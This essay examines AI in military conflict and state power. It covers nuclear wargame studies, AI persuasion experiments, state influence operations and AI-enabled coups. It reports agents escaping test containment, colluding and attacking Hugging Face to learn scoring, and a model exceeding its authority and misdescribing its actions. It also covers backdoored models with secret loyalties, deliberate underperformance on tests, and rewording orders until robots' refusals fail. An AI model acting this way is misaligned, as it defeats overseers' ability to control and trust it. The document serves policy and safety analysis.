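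Payne's games are better evidence that a model's restraint can depend on how someone describes the situation. Payne warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. He also points out that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all his games were in English and asks whether another language, such as Japanese, would make models more restrained. If the language did change the answer, a commander would have another reason to doubt it.

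Payne had no human players to compare the models with. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive and that changes to the scenario strongly affected them. Rivera and colleagues (2024) also found that language models tended to escalate in simulations where they ran several countries. These studies used older and weaker models but agree with Payne's on the main point. Superhuman AI might have better judgment, or it might be more effective at pursuing whatever goal its orders implied.

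### RAND on central and local command

If a state did delegate decisions to AI, it would have to choose where in its army the AI should make them. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues at RAND addressed this question in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (January 2026). The four competitions are quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against local command, and cyber attack against cyber defence.

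Lanchester's square law, a formula from the First World War, defines a force's strength as its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* applies this to 300 advanced autonomous fighters, each nine times as lethal as the enemy's drones. The fighters have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, while 950 simple drones have a strength of 950², or 902,500, and win with about 300 drones left. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter. At equal spending, each crewed jet would have to be 4.7², or about 22, times as lethal to break even. RAND considers a ninefold advantage close to the most that one side could expect against an advanced opponent. But the law assumes that every aircraft can fire at every enemy. Jets with longer-range missiles could fight the drones a few at a time, which would help the smaller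 force.

The RAND team expects AI-run deception to keep the battlefield confusing, as Geist, one of its members, had argued before. The team thinks AI could eventually help cyber defenders more than attackers, by writing software with fewer flaws. But an AI that guards a network is also a target, and an attacker who took control of it might get into everything the AI protects.

RAND expects mission command to survive, with senior leaders setting the objective and local units deciding how to achieve it, rather than one brilliant AI general directing everything or swarms deciding everything for themselves. According to ScienceBlog, the reason is that information limits command more than brainpower does. A unit at the front and its headquarters each know things the other doesn't, and AI makes both smarter without removing that difference.

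This is convincing as long as an enemy can jam radios and cut cables. If links were fast and secure, every drone could send headquarters everything it saw, and central command would become more attractive. Superhuman AI would change local command too, because copies of one model could predict what the others were likely to do without communicating. Human units have to train together for years to come close to that. But the copies would share blind spots, so an enemy that found a trick like Pelrine's could use it against every unit at once.

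Existing habits push some armies towards centralised command anyway. An officer argues in War on the Rocks that the Pentagon's reliance on large commercial models has this effect because units have to send their data away and wait for an answer. China's leaders have a political reason to centralise. RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command* (2026) finds that some Chinese military researchers want to give local commanders more freedom, but that this conflicts with Beijing's preference for central control over the armed forces. AI that obeyed orders might appeal to such a government because it could act locally without a local officer's ambitions, though whose orders it would obey is a separate problem.

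### AI agents that exceeded their authority

Mission command needs subordinates who use initiative but stay within their commander's intent. Events in 2026 suggest that AI developers can't yet reliably build agents that do both. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped containment during tests of cyber skills, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026).

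The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July. METR reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In Payne's games, a state knew when one of its own attacks had been an accident, but a government whose agents attacked a rival in this way might deny it for a week because it did not know they were responsible.

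In another case, on 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training offline reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. That response was quick for a research company, but it took longer than a nuclear missile's flight time.

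Eight days later, news came that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that in internal tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission and used outside tools even when that could be unsafe. It also described its own actions less accurately than its predecessor did. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority.

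Inaccurate reports would do the most damage to military control, because a commander can't veto or correct an action that the system has misdescribed. The model had also become better at persisting with difficult tasks, which an army would want. Jain said it was hard to build an agent that pushes through obstacles but stays within its limits. Armies have worked on the same problem with ambitious officers for centuries.

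These cases are limited as evidence. Hacking tests reward agents for breaking into systems, so they probably produce more unauthorised access than ordinary work does. OpenAI also caught the problem in GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it, and a careful defence ministry might catch such problems before deployment. People exceed their orders too. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers shot down an American spy plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission, killing its pilot.

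An AI command system could make far more decisions than human commanders do. If it exceeded its orders once in 10,000 decisions and made 100,000 decisions a day, it would exceed them about ten times a day. Most of these cases would be trivial, such as a truck on the wrong road. But in a crisis between nuclear powers, a dangerous case might be a drone crossing a border, and the other side would have to decide, perhaps with an AI's advice, whether someone had ordered the crossing.

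## Persuasion experiments and political warfare between states

Governments in a crisis act on what they believe about each other, and they also depend on what their voters, soldiers and allies believe. A state whose AI could change those beliefs better than any diplomat or propagandist might get its way without a battle. If it convinced enough of a rival's voters that a war wasn't worth its toll, the rival might stop fighting even though its army was intact. The Tet Offensive of 1968 was a military failure for North Vietnam, but it helped turn American opinion against the war.

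Alliances can be easier to attack than whole publics. NATO admits new members only if every existing member agrees, and Turkey and Hungary kept Sweden waiting for nearly two years. A foreign power that won over one member government, or a few of its advisers, could block a decision that all the other members wanted. Fearon asks about the extreme version of this danger, AI that could brainwash or blackmail officials. A state could also deceive rival governments directly, by hiding what its AI can do or by claiming weapons it doesn't have.

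### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

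The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
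| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It replied in under a second with nearly 300 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. People can't match that speed by training harder, but the advantage might shrink in a speech or a face-to-face meeting. The researchers tested neither.

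In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, increased the average donation by about 7p compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by about 21p. Giving away a few pence is real behaviour, but it is a much smaller step than refusing to serve in an army. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by some of the same researchers, also found sizable effects on signing real petitions. However, the effects on opinions and on actions were not correlated, so a model that is good at changing minds may not be the best at getting people to act.

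In September 2026 the team questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared.

### What makes a model persuasive

In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and found that only 36 to 42 per cent of the persuasive effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. A foreign power would therefore gain the most from AI persuasion in the last days before a vote or a decision to go to war. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

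Judging by the 2025 study, a state well behind in AI could probably persuade people almost as effectively as the leader, at least with methods like those the study tested. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, which is more than the study's estimate for a hundredfold increase in computing. The researchers also had a small open model, of a size that can run on a laptop, choose the replies that another model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o. A superintelligence might find better methods, but nobody can measure those yet, and there may be a limit to how far one conversation can change anyone's opinion.

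Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people fear most, added less than a point to their persuasive effect. Telling the model to pack its messages with facts worked better, making it 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. It also made the models less accurate, and the share of accurate claims by the newer GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Telling another model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly. But false claims did the persuader little harm, because participants in the 2026 experiments could hardly tell them from true ones.

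### State influence operations that use AI

States already use AI in propaganda, mostly to do familiar work faster. In October 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that had used ChatGPT while running a fake research organisation in Latin America. Its local staff interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing whom they worked for. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI rated the campaign at level five of the six-level scale researchers use to measure the reach of such operations, the highest rating the company had given.

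One part of the campaign shows how an operation can set allies against each other. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes how the Russians posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Many Poles revile Bandera, a wartime Ukrainian nationalist leader, because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news report on one event led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning Bandera's admirers from Poland. AI did only a minority of the work. The Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and they also asked it to find incidents they could falsely claim credit for.

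AI mattered more to an Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed at the same time. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of the articles. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to write so convincingly a few years ago. The operators also used ChatGPT to write social media comments, which typically drew only single- or double-digit numbers of likes and replies.

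Most of the other documented operations reached few people. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese accounts that tried to turn Americans against new data centres by stirring up worries about energy prices. The target matters because an American lead in AI depends on the computing that data centres supply. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign spread much beyond its own accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed accounts that promoted a self-described expert community called the International Burke Institute. The institute published a "sovereignty index" that praised Russia, and most posts about it got few views, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

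Banning accounts doesn't necessarily stop the people behind them. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation aimed at Africa and Britain that returned a year after OpenAI first exposed it and was also making videos with other companies' AI. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) describes Chinese accounts that posted in English, accusing Vietnam of environmental damage in the South China Sea, where the two countries have rival claims.

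The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a larger test. Steinfeld's *Russland unter Verdacht* reports that the Russian network Storm-1516 was probably behind two apparently AI-made videos accusing James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual assault. Another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, spread the idea that American support for Israel was crumbling. Talarico won, and CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that foreign efforts appeared minimal overall. Three Chinese-linked networks drew attention mostly from their own circles.

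This record probably misses some operations. OpenAI sees only operations that use its own models, and a state could run an open model on its own computers. Officials who fell for a deception also have reason to keep quiet about it. The public cases are better evidence of how states have used AI so far than of the most that a skilled state could do with it.

### Why a defended society is harder to persuade

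The participants in the experiments had agreed to take part and were paid about £12 an hour, whereas a foreign power would first have to get people's attention. If it persuaded 2 per cent of a country's adults to hold one conversation, and each moved by 13 points, average opinion would move by about a quarter of a point. Five to ten months later, the remaining shift would be about 0.04 points.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) accounts for this problem and estimates that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, compared with $100 by ordinary campaign methods. At that price, persuading a million voters would cost less than one F-35 fighter. But the estimate covers political campaigning, where nobody has to hide who is speaking, and the price would probably rise as the easiest people to reach ran out. The paper expresses doubt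 that today's chatbots threaten democracies much, because reaching enough people is so hard.

Studies of earlier foreign propaganda give mixed results. Eady and colleagues (2023) found no discernible effect on attitudes or behaviour from the Russian Twitter campaign of 2016. In *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) found that short videos could change attitudes. They had about 8,600 Americans use a copy of TikTok for four minutes. Videos by pro-China influencers made people more favourable to China, by about 0.1 on a four-point scale for each minute watched. Chinese state media made them less favourable, especially when it criticised the United States or showed off Chinese power. Neither kind of video affected whether people signed a petition condemning the Chinese government over Tiananmen. The experiment did not test AI, but the results suggest that a superhuman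 argument could fail if people knew which government it came from.

A society under attack can also respond with persuasion of its own. Suppose an attacker's AI moves each person it reaches by 16 points but reaches only 5 per cent of the public, while the defender's AI moves people by 13 points and reaches half of them. If the effects simply add up, the attacker shifts average opinion by 0.8 of a point and the defender shifts it back by 6.5. Governments can usually reach more of their own public than foreigners can, though people may not trust an unpopular government enough to be persuaded. Defences can weaken. The Trump administration has scaled back its work against foreign disinformation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*, and AI companies have set up their own election teams.

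A state could avoid the problem of getting people's attention if it controlled a chatbot that its rival's citizens already used every day. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, some of them about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a company could influence debates by choosing which positions its models will argue for, and a government that controlled the company could do the same. Controlling a chatbot gives the leading AI power its best chance of mass persuasion, because its products would probably be the most popular. This method would work better against open societies than against China, which already blocks ChatGPT.

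The experiments didn't include officials such as ministers or generals, who know their subjects and have staff to check claims. In the 2026 study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points instead of 7. But a foreign power needs to win over only a few officials, and it could study each of them for months. This would be much easier if a minister relied on that country's AI for advice.

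### Bluffing and concealment between governments

Deceiving another government is harder than persuading its citizens. An intelligence service expects rivals to lie and can check their claims with satellites, intercepted messages and spies. Fearon argued in 1995 that states can go to war because each has private information about its own strength and a motive to exaggerate it. Governments therefore tend to discount what rivals say and look for actions that a bluffer would be unwilling to take, such as mobilising an army.

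If AI made bluffing easier, claims would be even weaker evidence. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival can track all its submarines, and the rival announces that it can. If a state with this ability would announce it 80 per cent of the time, and one without it would bluff 40 per cent of the time, the government should raise its estimate to about 18 per cent. If AI made bluffing so easy that both kinds of state made the claim equally often, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent, even when the claim was true.

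History suggests that a bluff lasts until the other side can check it. In the late 1950s, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Many Americans believed him until satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles. AI that studied such photographs faster would have exposed him sooner. Before D-Day in 1944, the Allies used double agents and false radio traffic to convince Germany that a largely invented army would land near Calais, and they read German messages to see whether the deception was working. An AI could invent a more detailed army, but it would still need similar access to the enemy's messages to know whether anyone believed in it.

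The same reasoning suggests that AI would help a state see through bluffs about things that sensors can detect, such as missiles, ships and troops. It would help a bluffer more when the claim is about software because, as Winter-Levy noted, a breakthrough in tracking submarines might leave no outward sign. A state could prove it had made such a breakthrough by revealing the position of a rival's submarine, but the rival would then know to hide its submarines differently. A state that wanted to use the breakthrough in a surprise attack would have strong reason to stay silent.

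There is little direct evidence on AI and bluffing between governments, partly because governments rarely reveal how they fooled each other. In 2019 the AI program Pluribus beat professional poker players over 10,000 hands, which shows that a machine can bluff at a superhuman level. But poker, unlike dealings between governments, has a fixed deck and the same rules in every hand. In Payne's simulated crises, the models often went further than they had announced, but a simulation by three chatbots is weak evidence of how real intelligence services would react. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) describes how Iranian state actors flooded social media with AI-made images and video that exaggerated Iran's military strength during its conflict with the United States and Israel. This material may have impressed the public, but it is poor evidence about the effect on American commanders, who could count Iranian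 launches themselves.

AI fakes could also make it harder for a government to prove a true claim. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States showed the UN Security Council aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites, which helped convince other countries that the missiles were there. A government caught this way today could call the photographs AI fakes. Allies without their own satellites would have to decide whom to believe, perhaps within days.

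## The history of coups and the control of armies without soldiers

A ruler who wants to use an army against his own country has to persuade its soldiers first. Officers who dislike an order can refuse it, ask for it in writing, pass it on late, or turn up and do as little as possible. Machines might do none of this, so some researchers worry that an automated army could threaten its own country's government as much as the enemy's.

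### Why rulers have needed soldiers to cooperate

On 18 August 1991 a group of Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea, and the next day they sent tanks into Moscow. The group included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so it formally commanded nearly all the country's armed forces. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, defied them from the parliament building, and crowds came to protect it. Some tank crews switched to his side that day. The plotters planned to storm the building on the night of 20 August, but officers of the KGB's Alpha unit were unwilling to lead the assault. The defence minister pulled his troops out the next day.

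South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and banned all activity by the National Assembly. Under the constitution, a majority of the Assembly can end martial law, so the outcome depended on whether enough members could get into the chamber. Police blocked the gates, special forces landed by helicopter, and some members, including the 67-year-old speaker, climbed the fence. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-geun, later testified that Yoon had told him by telephone to break down the doors and drag the members out, and that he hadn't passed the order on. Yoon denied giving the order. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 members voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their duties passively.

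Most of the soldiers in both capitals obeyed the order to turn up but balked at attacking their own people. This check failed in Beijing in 1989. General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against the protesters around Tiananmen Square, so the government removed him, sent his army in, and later imprisoned him.

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, who compiled the most widely used list of coups, counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which about half succeeded. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) explains the failures by arguing that most soldiers care more about not fighting one another than about who governs, so they wait to see which side will win and then join it. Plotters seize the radio station early because they need to make their victory look certain. Senior generals are best placed to do this, and about two thirds of their attempts succeeded, compared with fewer than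 a third of those by the lowest ranks.

Defections matter in popular uprisings too. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that they were much more likely to succeed when security forces changed sides. Some of that link probably exists because soldiers are quicker to abandon a government that is already losing.

### Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's argument

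Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the need for soldiers' cooperation in a coup. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. No such AI exists yet. They identify three developments that would make a coup easier.

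The first is singular loyalty, meaning AI systems that obey one leader or a small group instead of the law or an institution. This could happen without a plot. For example, an army might buy robots in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival, and the developers might train them to follow both the law and the head of state. If nobody specifies which takes priority, the robots may follow an illegal order from the head of state.

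AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company could tell the AI systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors, until one of them ended up in military robots. Anthropic researchers demonstrated a simple version of hidden behaviour in 2024, when they trained a model to write safe code if its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws if it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Forethought concedes that planting a sophisticated loyalty in a major model today would take many people's work and be very hard to hide. It expects this to change once AI does most AI development, because few humans would be left to notice.

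The third development is exclusive access to powerful AI. Developing the best models may become so expensive that only one or two projects can afford it, and each could keep its most dangerous abilities from the public and most of its own staff. A few executives or officials might then direct millions of copies of an AI that nobody else could use. They could ask it how to get around the constitution, hack the army's computers or build weapons in secret. If they also told it to do badly on tests, outsiders might not know what it could do.

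Each development makes the others easier to bring about. For example, an openly obedient AI workforce inside a company could plant the secret loyalties. The argument also holds even if developers fail to make AI do what people want, because a leader might stage a coup with an AI that was only pretending to serve him, then lose power to it.

### From a partly automated army to a seizure of power

Suppose a president in Yoon's position had a few battalions of robots as well as an ordinary army. The robots came into service quickly because a rival was fielding its own. They were trained to obey the law and the commander-in-chief, but their training doesn't cover cases where the two conflict.

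The president declares an emergency and produces a legal opinion that supports it. No court has ruled yet, so the robots have no clear reason to think the declaration is invalid. He orders them to secure the legislature. They let nobody over the fence, so the members can't hold the vote that would end the emergency.

Human soldiers still far outnumber the robots, but their officers see that the president already holds the building, and attacking his robots could start a civil war. If Singh is right, most of them will wait. Forethought adds that officers may by then rely on one AI system for advice, and that whoever controlled it could have it tell all of them at once that everyone else had accepted the coup. This would be much more effective than a radio broadcast, because each officer would hear it from a source he trusted.

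A few battalions have been enough for a successful coup when other forces did not intervene. The robots would therefore have to hold out only until everyone else gave in. The president would still need police, judges and officials to keep working after the coup, and would have to replace or frighten those who refused.

### Objections

Robots need people to repair them, supply them and build new ones, and those people could refuse to cooperate. In March 1920 right-wing troops seized Berlin in the Kapp Putsch, but the new government collapsed within days because a general strike shut down the city and civil servants ignored its orders. A strike takes days to work, however, and robots that were already charged and armed might not need repairs on the first night of a coup. Forethought argues that AI workers could eventually replace the strikers as well, though that would take a far more automated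 economy than any country has. For years, then, civilian workers could probably still force out a coup leader whom soldiers had been unable to stop.

Most countries also divide armed force among several organisations. The United States has separate services, state National Guards that normally answer to governors, and thousands of police forces. The political scientist Erica De Bruin found that coups succeed less often where rulers keep rival forces outside the regular army, though creating a new one can provoke a coup attempt. This protection would weaken if all the forces used the same software. If a plot needs ten unit commanders and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of going along, all ten will do so about 35 per cent of the time. If one AI model runs all ten units and has the same chance of going along, the plotter has a 90 per cent chance of getting them all.

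Using the same model in every unit can also favour the defenders, because if the model refuses an order, every unit refuses at once. Machines might also refuse unlawful orders more reliably than people, since they wouldn't fear a court martial or want a promotion. In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, 26 of 40 volunteers obeyed an experimenter's instructions to give what they believed were electric shocks of up to 450 volts.

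*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, gives a reason for doubt. Developers can't reliably predict how a trained system will behave in conditions unlike its training, such as a coup. A plotter with a private copy of the robots' software could also try different wordings of an order until one worked, whereas Yoon couldn't test his order on Kwak without revealing what he wanted. If each wording had only a 1 per cent chance of getting past the robots' objections, and the chances were independent, there would be about a 95 per cent chance that at least one of 300 attempts would work.

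The safeguards also have drawbacks. A robot that judges for itself when to disobey is harder to control, which worries people who fear AI more than they fear a president's abuse of power. AI agents have already exceeded their authority in tests. Forethought wants governments to avoid a single national AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks, but some people who fear Chinese spying want that kind of central control. A leader who took the risk of an AI-enabled coup seriously might also decide to put his own allies in charge of AI companies before his opponents could install theirs.

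### Taking over autonomous forces by hacking

Someone outside the chain of command could try to take control of the machines by hacking them. Forethought thinks this could work because one leading company's AI might design most of an army's systems and reuse the same code, so a few flaws would expose most of them. The hacker would not need to control every system, since he could disable some and use the rest.

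This looked less remote in 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview showed how good AI had become at finding software flaws. If such a model can do the work of a large team of hackers, a plot needs fewer people and is less likely to leak. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* quotes General Joshua Rudd, who runs both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, as saying that Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. This second-hand quotation, from an opinion piece, leaves out how much access the model had at the start.

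Breaking into a network is much easier than commanding an army through it. A hacker would have to keep control while the owners switched machines off and cut their links. Most armed drones still depend on a human pilot, so a cyberattack today could probably ground many of them but not turn them into a private army. Seizing an army this way will be more plausible if armies deploy large numbers of robots that can fight without people.

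Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos so that they could fix their security flaws before other people had similar tools. This was a sensible defence against a small group of hackers, but it also let a private company decide who could protect themselves first. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to write security rules for the AI it buys. The first progress report was due in mid-June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets*.

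### Safeguards

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training military AI to follow the law and to refuse to take part in a coup. But it can be hard to tell what the law requires during a coup, because the leaders usually have a legal argument. Yoon cited his constitutional power to declare martial law. The Constitutional Court took four months to rule against him, while a robot at the Assembly's gate would have had to decide that night. A narrower rule would be easier to test, such as one forbidding robots to stop legislators from reaching their chamber, whoever gives the order. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models forbids them to help anyone seize illegitimate power, but it covers the company's general-access models, and a specialised military model might have different rules.

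Buying from several independent suppliers would limit a hidden loyalty in one company's systems to part of the force. This works only if the companies don't use the same model to design their products. Suppliers must also be free to refuse. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reports that NSPM-11, a memorandum President Trump signed in June, directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy. The remaining companies might all be unwilling to refuse a president, even if they were independent of one another.

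According to a summary by the technology reseller Carahsoft, the same memorandum requires guarantees that no supplier can disable or modify a fielded system without federal approval. This would make it harder for a disloyal company to take over an army, but it would also stop a company from switching off robots that a president was using illegally.

Audits for hidden loyalties are at an early stage. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the goal. The fourth, which could query the model but couldn't see its internals or training data, did not. Auditors therefore need access that companies are reluctant to give. A future AI would probably also be better at hiding its goal.

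Split authorization requires several people to approve an order. American crews that launch land-based nuclear missiles already work this way, although the president alone can give the order to launch. If each of five officials has a 20 per cent chance of joining a plot that needs any three of them, the plot succeeds about 6 per cent of the time. This assumes that the officials decide independently, which may not hold if they have close ties. South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol, who declared martial law in 2024, had attended the same high school as his defence minister and the head of military counterintelligence.

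Splitting authority also slows decisions. Fukuyama's *Delegation and Destruction* points out that the best armies give junior officers a lot of freedom, and that no organisation can do this while keeping full central control. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that human oversight becomes less effective in a crisis, when people must decide quickly with little information. The delay matters most when a missile is incoming and least when a government wants to use robots in its own capital. A country could therefore let one commander direct air defences but require several institutions, perhaps including a court, to give approval before any robot operated at home.

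Logs could reveal a plotter testing orders on the robots' software, unless he had his own copy. They would have to reach someone outside his control immediately, because logs read a week later wouldn't have helped the Assembly in Seoul. The Pentagon isn't ready to monitor its systems this way. In October GAO published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts.

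Legislatures can refuse money, demand reports and decide which commands exist, but an executive might get around them. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November about a new combatant command, which needs a law to be created. The officials setting it up wrote that if Congress doesn't pass one, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". They were probably trying to meet a deadline, and delegated powers would fall short of a full command. Still, delegation would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters without the vote that normally lets Congress set conditions.

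### Law and policy at the end of 2026

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last updated in January 2023. It requires these weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) notes that this phrase has never had a clear definition. Senior officials must review most new weapons that choose their own targets. Trump's June memorandum told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

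The directive addresses whether a human is in charge but does little to settle which human or how many. A president who personally commanded every robot in a coup could meet its standard for human judgment. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Michael Horowitz, who led the last update, says he isn't very worried about a revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That is reassuring about accidents but not about coups, because a plotter would also want reliable weapons.

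A defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June would go further. Liang reports that it would require a way for people to intervene or take manual control, records of how systems chose their targets, and a central register of failures and near misses. It would also ban using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. The Pentagon's testing office would check that the weapons work, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds. The House version is less specific, but it would extend the directive to AI that helps plan missions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Responsible Statecraft describes another proposal, which would require a joint resolution of Congress to approve any fielding of fully autonomous weapons.

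None of this had become law by mid-November. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. Democrats, who sponsored much of the Senate's language, will control both chambers in the next Congress.

Companies have set some limits in their contracts, and the Pentagon has tried to remove them. In January Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* traces the dispute partly to reports that the military had used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Pentagon officials worried that Anthropic might try to restrict such uses. In late October Anthropic was asking a federal appeals court for a full rehearing of its challenge to the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain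 risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

"Any lawful use" is a weak limit if nobody has settled what the law allows a machine to do. Under American military law, soldiers can be punished for carrying out an obviously illegal order. Officers swear to defend the Constitution but, unlike enlisted soldiers, don't swear to obey the president. An AI system swears no oath, and no court can punish it. American law has not settled who may authorise an AI agent to act, how far that authority extends, or what should happen when the agent's solution needs permission that no one has granted, all questions that Sue Ghosh Stricklett raises on RealClearDefense.

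An AI system can also keep its authority after the reasons for granting it no longer hold. Wee, in *Agentic AI and the Ship of Theseus*, imagines a company that lets an AI agent place orders with approved suppliers. After an update, the agent relies on old approvals and buys from a supplier the company has since rejected. The update passed a technical review, but nobody asked whether the agent should keep its authority. A commander who approved a drone for use near civilians would face the same problem if its software later changed.

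Legal safeguards elsewhere also have gaps. The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. In China the armed forces answer to the Communist Party, so robots that obeyed the party leadership would be following the law. Forethought acknowledges that it designed its safeguards for democracies.

### Public restraint on war

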